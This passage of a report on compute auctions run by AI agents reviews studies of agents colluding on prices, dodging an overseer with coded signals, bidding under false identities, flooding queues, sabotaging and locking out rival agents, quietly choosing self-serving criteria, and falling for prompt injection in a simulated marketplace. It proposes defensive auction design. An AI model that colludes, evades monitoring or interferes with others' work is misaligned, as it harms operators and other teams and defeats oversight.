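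The instruction to maximise points explained only part of this behaviour. Without it, DeepSeek R1 accepted the channel 68% of the time, down from 100%, but GPT-4.1 and all the open models that had accepted before still accepted every time. Most of the alliances GPT-4.1 proposed never formed because it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, which refused. One agent that refuses can therefore protect the others, as long as the agent proposing the alliance does not ask a more willing partner.

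Neither game is an auction, and Zeng and Rudzicz tested the tools in actual play with only four small open models. Still, their results suggest that an operator can't learn much from an agent's refusal to join something described as a cartel. Teams are more likely to ask an agent to "coordinate schedules" than to rig an auction.

### How compute buyers differ from these sellers

Most of these agents were sellers trying to raise prices, and buyers who hold back face different risks. A seller that asks for too much loses the sale, as many of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers apparently did. In a uniform-price auction, the teams in the first example risk almost nothing by asking for two, one and one blocks, so buyers may find tacit collusion easier. But a team that needs all of a large bundle by Friday can't ask for less without giving up the job.

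Buyers who pay in credits also have less to gain from colluding. When only A and B hold back, the price falls from 5 to 2 for everyone, so C saves 60% of its spending just as they do and can bid more against them next week. A ring gains more if payments are in money, or if its members can use their savings to outbid teams that weren't in that week's auction. If credits expire soon, a ring is useful mainly for taking blocks from outsiders.

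The prompts are another difference. In nearly all the experiments, the prompt told agents to maximise profit, and the one in the forum post added that they should not worry about anything else. A team would more likely ask its agent to finish certain jobs within a budget. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents with such instructions form bidding rings, but they would still benefit from lower prices because the same budget would pay for more jobs.

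Collusion could be more likely in a company's internal auction than in the experiments, because teams in the same company talk all the time and may see nothing wrong with agreeing on who needs the machines this week. Such an agreement can even be useful. If team A tells team B that its deadline is on Friday and B can wait, they may reach the efficient allocation with less effort than by bidding. But the operator can't easily distinguish this from an agreement to shut out team C.

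Teams may also all use the same model. Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choice at the same time, which could help them settle on the same low bid. This tendency could also make a bidding ring collapse. In a repeated game where agents could communicate and each gained in the short run by betraying the others, they all defected together.

### What an operator can do about rings

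#### Blocking messages

Removing the message channel should at least make it harder for bidders to divide up blocks or take turns. Doing so reduced attempts to coordinate in Agrawal and colleagues' market, but the agents studied by Fish and colleagues, Lee, and Anthropic all kept prices high or matched prices without a channel. Agents have also found ways to communicate when their operators believed they were isolated. Cutting off communication can also cause problems. In another Anthropic experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue when they had no other way to coordinate.

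#### Hiding names

In the vending contest, the agents used human pseudonyms and didn't know which model was behind each name, but they could still email one another, make agreements and remember who had broken them. To stop bidders from tracking one another across auctions, an operator would have to change the pseudonyms every time. Teams might still recognise one another by their requests, for example if only one of them ever asks for 512 machines.

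#### Publishing less

An operator may be able to reduce collusion by publishing the clearing price without the individual bids. Yao and colleagues found that larger groups of agents didn't jointly hold back their bids when they saw only total bids, and Bichler and colleagues' results also suggest that limiting what agents see helps. But when Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that didn't, the first kept returning to a high price and the second learned to stay just below it, so both kept their prices above cost.

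The Q-learning programs competed harder once they knew the lowest winning bid, which is a reason not to hide everything. An operator doesn't know in advance which kind of software teams will use, and it can't stop a team from giving its agent a detailed history of the team's own results. Publishing only the price is probably a reasonable compromise in auctions with many bidders, although teams then have a harder time checking the operator's work.

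#### Setting a reserve price

A reserve price limits what a ring can gain, whether or not its members communicate. In the example, a reserve of 5 removes the whole benefit of asking for two, one and one blocks. But if the operator sets the reserve at 6.50, C drops out and one block stays idle, which loses 6 credits of value. Choosing the right reserve is difficult because it requires price information that the auction was meant to provide.

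Past clearing prices are a poor basis for setting a reserve price, because a successful bidding ring lowers them and would then lower the reserve too. Google's 2009 formula avoids this problem by using each resource's cost and utilization. If a ring's members use all the machines, utilization stays high, which keeps the reserve price high.

The operator could go further and sell blocks at a fixed price without bidding. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proves that colluders then gain nothing by understating their values, since the values they report no longer affect the price. If demand at that price exceeds supply, ring members may instead overstate their values, requesting extra blocks to take some from outsiders.

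The operator can also vary the supply without announcing it. Suppose it offers only three blocks in the first example, while the teams still ask for two, one and one. C's bid of 6 now loses and sets the price, as it would with honest bids, so the ring gains nothing that week. This wastes the fourth block if it sits idle, but the operator could use it for maintenance or its own jobs.

#### Monitoring agents

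The overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment reduced coordination and brought the average price down to $86.24. After it restricted messages, some sellers signaled with single characters instead, such as a downward arrow, which could mean that the others should lower their prices. One agent planned a message to gauge the other sellers' mood "without signaling collusion or price fixing". When the chief executive's threat was also in the prompt, the overseer had almost no effect on the price.

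Telling agents not to collude may not work. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study, as Lee describes it, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. Asking a model whether it would collude isn't a useful check either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered that it would not, although agents based on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment.

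Monitoring bids is more promising than reading messages, because a ring has to change its bids to have any effect. The operator could look for weeks in which requests add up to exactly the number of blocks on sale, or for teams that regularly take turns winning. Neither pattern proves collusion, since three teams with stable needs might honestly make the same requests, and teams with different deadlines naturally take turns. But the operator can ask those teams what another block would have been worth to them, and compare their answers with what they bid the next time blocks are scarce.

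## False identities, flooded queues and interference with rivals

A bidding ring needs several teams that trust one another, but a single team can sometimes get the same benefit by bidding under several names. Auction designers usually assume that each bidder is a separate team, that sending a request does no harm, that rivals compete only through their bids, and that only a bid's terms matter. Teams and their agents can exploit each of these assumptions.

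### One team under two names

Suppose an operator sells two blocks of compute in a VCG auction, where each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Team A values the pair at 7 credits and team B at 6, and neither has any use for a single block. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 6.

Now B enters as two bidders, B1 and B2, which each bid 7 for one block. Their bids total 14, so they win both blocks. Without B1, the best allocation would be worth 7 to the others. With B1, they still get 7, because B2 wins a block for which it bid 7. B1 therefore pays nothing, and neither does B2. Total value falls from 7 to 6, and revenue from 6 to zero. In Ausubel and Milgrom's licence example, two separate companies paid nothing for the same reason.

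B has to bid far more than the blocks are worth to it. If each name offers b credits, with b between 3.5 and 7, each pays 7 − b, and B gains

6 − 2(7 − b) = 2b − 8

This is positive only if b is above 4. The plan also fails if another team wants a single block. If C offers 5 for one, B1 and B2 each have to pay 5, so B pays 10 for a pair worth 6. B therefore needs to know who else is bidding, which it would learn from a public board.

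Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if a bidder can never do better than by bidding its true values under one name. They prove that no auction for bundles can be both false-name-proof and always efficient.

1. Teams J and K each value one block at 7, and team L values the pair at 12. J and K should win. J would still win if it claimed any value above 5, because 5 + 7 = 12, so it can't have to pay more than about 5. Otherwise it would gain by claiming less. The same is true of K, so the two pay about 10 at most.
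2. K stays away, and J values each block at 7 and the pair at 14. J should win both. It can't have to pay more than about 10, because it could enter under two names and recreate the first case.
3. J values each block at only 5.50 and the pair at 11. L should now win with its 12. But if J claims 7 per block, it gets the pair for about 10 and gains about 1 credit, so honest bidding isn't always best after all.

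The problem comes from teams that want bundles. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is safe from false names if the blocks are identical and no team values an extra block more than the one before. In the earlier example with four blocks, A won two and paid 7. If A had bid for them under two names, each would have paid B's losing bid of 5, for a total of 10.

The effect of extra names is different under other rules. Under proportional share, two bids of 5 credits buy as much as one bid of 10. If the operator instead sets a fixed price and draws lots among the teams that accept, a second name raises a team's chance from 1 in 3 to 2 in 4. Extra names can also bring in extra credits. Most projects in Mirage started with 1,000 credits, so a team that registered twice would have doubled its budget, whatever the auction rule.

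### What the remedies cost

The operator can check who is behind each name. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) points out that telephone networks identify their users through SIM cards. A company could similarly tie each bidder to a team in its staff directory. This stops bidders from inventing names, but a friendly team can still let another team bid under its name. In a public market, a customer could set up several companies to bid under different names, and thorough checks take time and put off honest buyers.

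The operator can also charge a fee for each name. In the two-block example, a fee of 3 credits would remove B's gain of 6, because B would pay it twice. But honest teams would pay it too, and a team with a job worth 2 credits would stay away. The fee also has to rise with the value of what is on sale. A refundable deposit is easier on honest teams, but B would also get its deposits back, since its two names would look like any other winners.

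A third option is a rule that is immune to splitting. The simplest is to sell all m machines as one lot in a second-price auction. A second name is then useless, but as with a single lot on a clock, the rule guarantees only 1/m of the greatest possible total value. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, prove that no false-name-proof rule can guarantee more than

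2/(m + 1)

if it meets a few conditions that they consider mild. Suppose four different machines are for sale. One team offers 10 credits for all four, another offers just under 10 for the first machine, and three more teams offer just under 5 for one each of the others. The four small bids total almost 25, but a false-name-proof rule of this kind has to give everything to the first team. If the small bids could win, a team that would lose on its own could invent the others. The rule therefore achieves 10 out of 25, or 40%. With 64 machines, the limit is about 3%.

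These are worst cases, and an operator may usually do much better. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) reports that a more flexible rule beat the single lot in simulations. However, Iwasaki and colleagues found that the more sophisticated rules they examined guarantee nothing in the worst case.

The operator might even do best to keep VCG and tolerate some false names. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) shows that if having other items makes an item worth at most α times as much to a bidder, VCG still achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total value in equilibrium. This holds provided bidders never risk a loss and their bids respect the same limit. In one of the paper's examples, a company values a single licence at $1 billion and the pair at $8 billion,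 so α is 7 and the guarantee is one eighth. A rival that values the pair at $4 billion can use false names to take both licences, which halves the total value.

A team that needs sixty-four machines or none gets no value until it has the sixty-fourth. No finite α fits that valuation, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the kind of job that makes false names profitable. Inside a company, checking identities is probably the easiest remedy, because the company already knows its teams.

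### Agents that can copy themselves

To bid under ten names, a person has to run ten accounts and keep their stories consistent, which a language-model agent can do with very little effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent could register several times and pose as multiple counterparties, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The agent could then distort any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. Anthropic also notes that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will.

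Duplicate bidders run by one team are hard to detect from their behaviour, because separate teams may use the same model and so behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their code branches the same name. Two identical bids are therefore weak evidence that one team made both.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what happens when one seller controls several identities. Twelve seller identities offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and language models played both sides. One dishonest seller ran some of these identities and advertised poor cars as good ones, writing in a different style under each identity. After each purchase, buyers rated the identity they bought from. When one of the dishonest seller's identities fell below a rating of 0.3 out of 1, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

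| False identities among 12 sellers | Share of revenue they earned | Bids per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 5% | about 10 |
| 9 | 10–17% | about 6 |

The false sellers earned much less than a proportional share of the revenue. Buyers bid less often when there were more false sellers, partly because there were fewer good cars to buy. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the false sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. This gap helped buyers, but they didn't use it consistently. With six false identities, prompting buyers to compare price, rating and description cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

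New identities started with a score of 0.8, well above what the false sellers had earned, so those sellers benefited from replacing their names. A lower starting score would reduce this benefit but make it harder for honest newcomers to get business.

Karten and colleagues assigned the identities, so their results don't show whether an agent would invent names on its own. They also ran each condition only three times. An auction that compares only bids has no ratings to manipulate, so the closest parallel to their experiment is a public GPU market in which buyers rate the companies that supply the machines.

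### When sending a request costs nothing

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood, so it isn't clear how much capacity was lost.

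Agents can flood a queue without any of them being hostile. Suppose ten teams each ask for a machine once a second, and whoever asks first when one becomes free gets it. Each team has a 10% chance of getting the machine. If one team asks 30 times a second, its chance rises to 30/39, or 77%. Once all ten do the same, each is back at 10%, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. Agents based on the same model are likely to discover this tactic at about the same time.

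Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. The operator can also change what a request costs or achieves.

A small fee would have made the flood expensive, provided it also applied to unsuccessful requests. At 0.001 credits per request, an average accepted job in that run would have cost about 20 credits in fees, while a team that asked only once would have paid 0.001 credits.

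The operator could limit requests without a currency by accepting one per team per minute and ignoring the rest. But a team with ten names could then send ten requests a minute, so the limit works only if the operator knows which names belong to the same team. The limit would also delay an honest team whose plans change several times in a minute.

Periodic clearing removes the reward for asking often. The operator collects requests for an hour, keeps only each team's latest one and compares them all together. A team that sends ten thousand requests then has the same chance as a team that sends one. But teams have to wait, and some of Mirage's users couldn't wait even an hour. Clearing every minute, as Google's market does, would suit most of those users. The operator still needs a rate limit, because a flood of requests just before the deadline could keep other teams' bids from arriving.

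### Agents that interfere with one another

A team that can damage a rival's job doesn't have to outbid that rival. Suppose team A wins a block of compute for 8 credits and team B makes A's job fail. A may not have enough credits left to bid again, and B can then buy the next block for less. No payment rule prevents this, because the interference happens outside the auction.

Anthropic tested how agents behave when they can reach one another's work. It had three copies of the same model rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

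Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid one another's work, stopped one another's programs and protected their own, sometimes by disguising them. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- force, when one agent locked the others out
- withdrawal, when all but one refused to continue
- truce, when all three agreed on a resolution
- no settlement within the four hours

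With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. In many successful episodes, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Anthropic counted some episodes as truces even though one agent had first locked the others out and only later reversed this. A team whose job stopped during the lockout would still have lost that time. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action faster but aren't necessarily better at coordinating.

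In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed this as an "objective, verifiable criterion" while noting privately that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and in one episode an agent reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the task their users had assigned them.

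Agents for competing teams could do something similar. If two teams want the same machines, the agent for the team with many short jobs might propose giving the machines to whichever team finishes more jobs per hour. That sounds neutral, and the other agent might accept without asking its team. An operator can avoid this by setting the allocation rule before it knows who will benefit, and by requiring a person's approval before an agent gives up a block that its team has won.

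Anthropic's experiment put agents in harsher competition than most shared clusters do. Only one language could win, and the agents had enough control over the machine to lock one another out. Teams that want compute can usually wait or use other machines. The operator should still keep administrator rights to itself and separate the teams' jobs so that agents can't interfere with one another. These restrictions make it harder for teams to share data or help one another fix a broken job. Agents also need a quick way to reach a person, since an agent that can't report a conflict may try to settle it alone.

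### Claims that sway the auctioneer

In Diagon, the simulated job market, agents chose offers partly by reading how the bidder proposed to do the work. An operator could similarly have a language model read each team's reasons for wanting machines and decide who gets them. The wording of a bid would then affect who wins, as well as its price.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such wording sways buyers in *Magentic Marketplace*. In their simulated market, built mostly by researchers at Microsoft, agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors on behalf of customers. Some businesses used their descriptions to invent awards, make up thousands of happy customers or falsely warn that competitors were unsafe. Others added text that looked like a system instruction to choose them, a technique called prompt injection.

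GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and inserted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the most forceful instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist better. But the operator would have to test each new model, and bidders would be looking for new wording that gets past it.

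All the models, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as responding later. Their separate test of search-result order used identical businesses. If the offers in the first-offer test were identical too, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first one. In a compute auction, though, the same habit would give the machines to the fastest agent instead of the team that needs them most.

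Negotiation gives bidders more chances to influence a model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in trade between AI agents, warns that a model may be open to persuasion or may give too much weight to the first number proposed.

The operator can avoid these problems by accepting bids only through a form with fields for the number of machines, the hours and the team's maximum price, and using fixed code to choose the winners. If one team bids 10 credits for a block and another bids 8 and adds that its job is critical to the company, the program picks the 10-credit bid. It also waits for the deadline before comparing bids, so bidding first doesn't help.

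The program will sometimes ignore a good reason. The job with the bid of 8 may be critical, and if so, managers should give that team more credits before the auction. Language models can still help each team turn its plans into a bid, since a team has little reason to deceive its own agent. But those agents may read a public bid board, so the board should show only numbers, because rivals could use comments or job names to influence the agents.

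Bidders can exploit fixed code too, as Mirage's users did when they split one job into several bids. But it gives the same result every time it runs on the same bids, so an operator can replay an auction, see which bids displaced others, and test a new rule on the old bids before adopting it.
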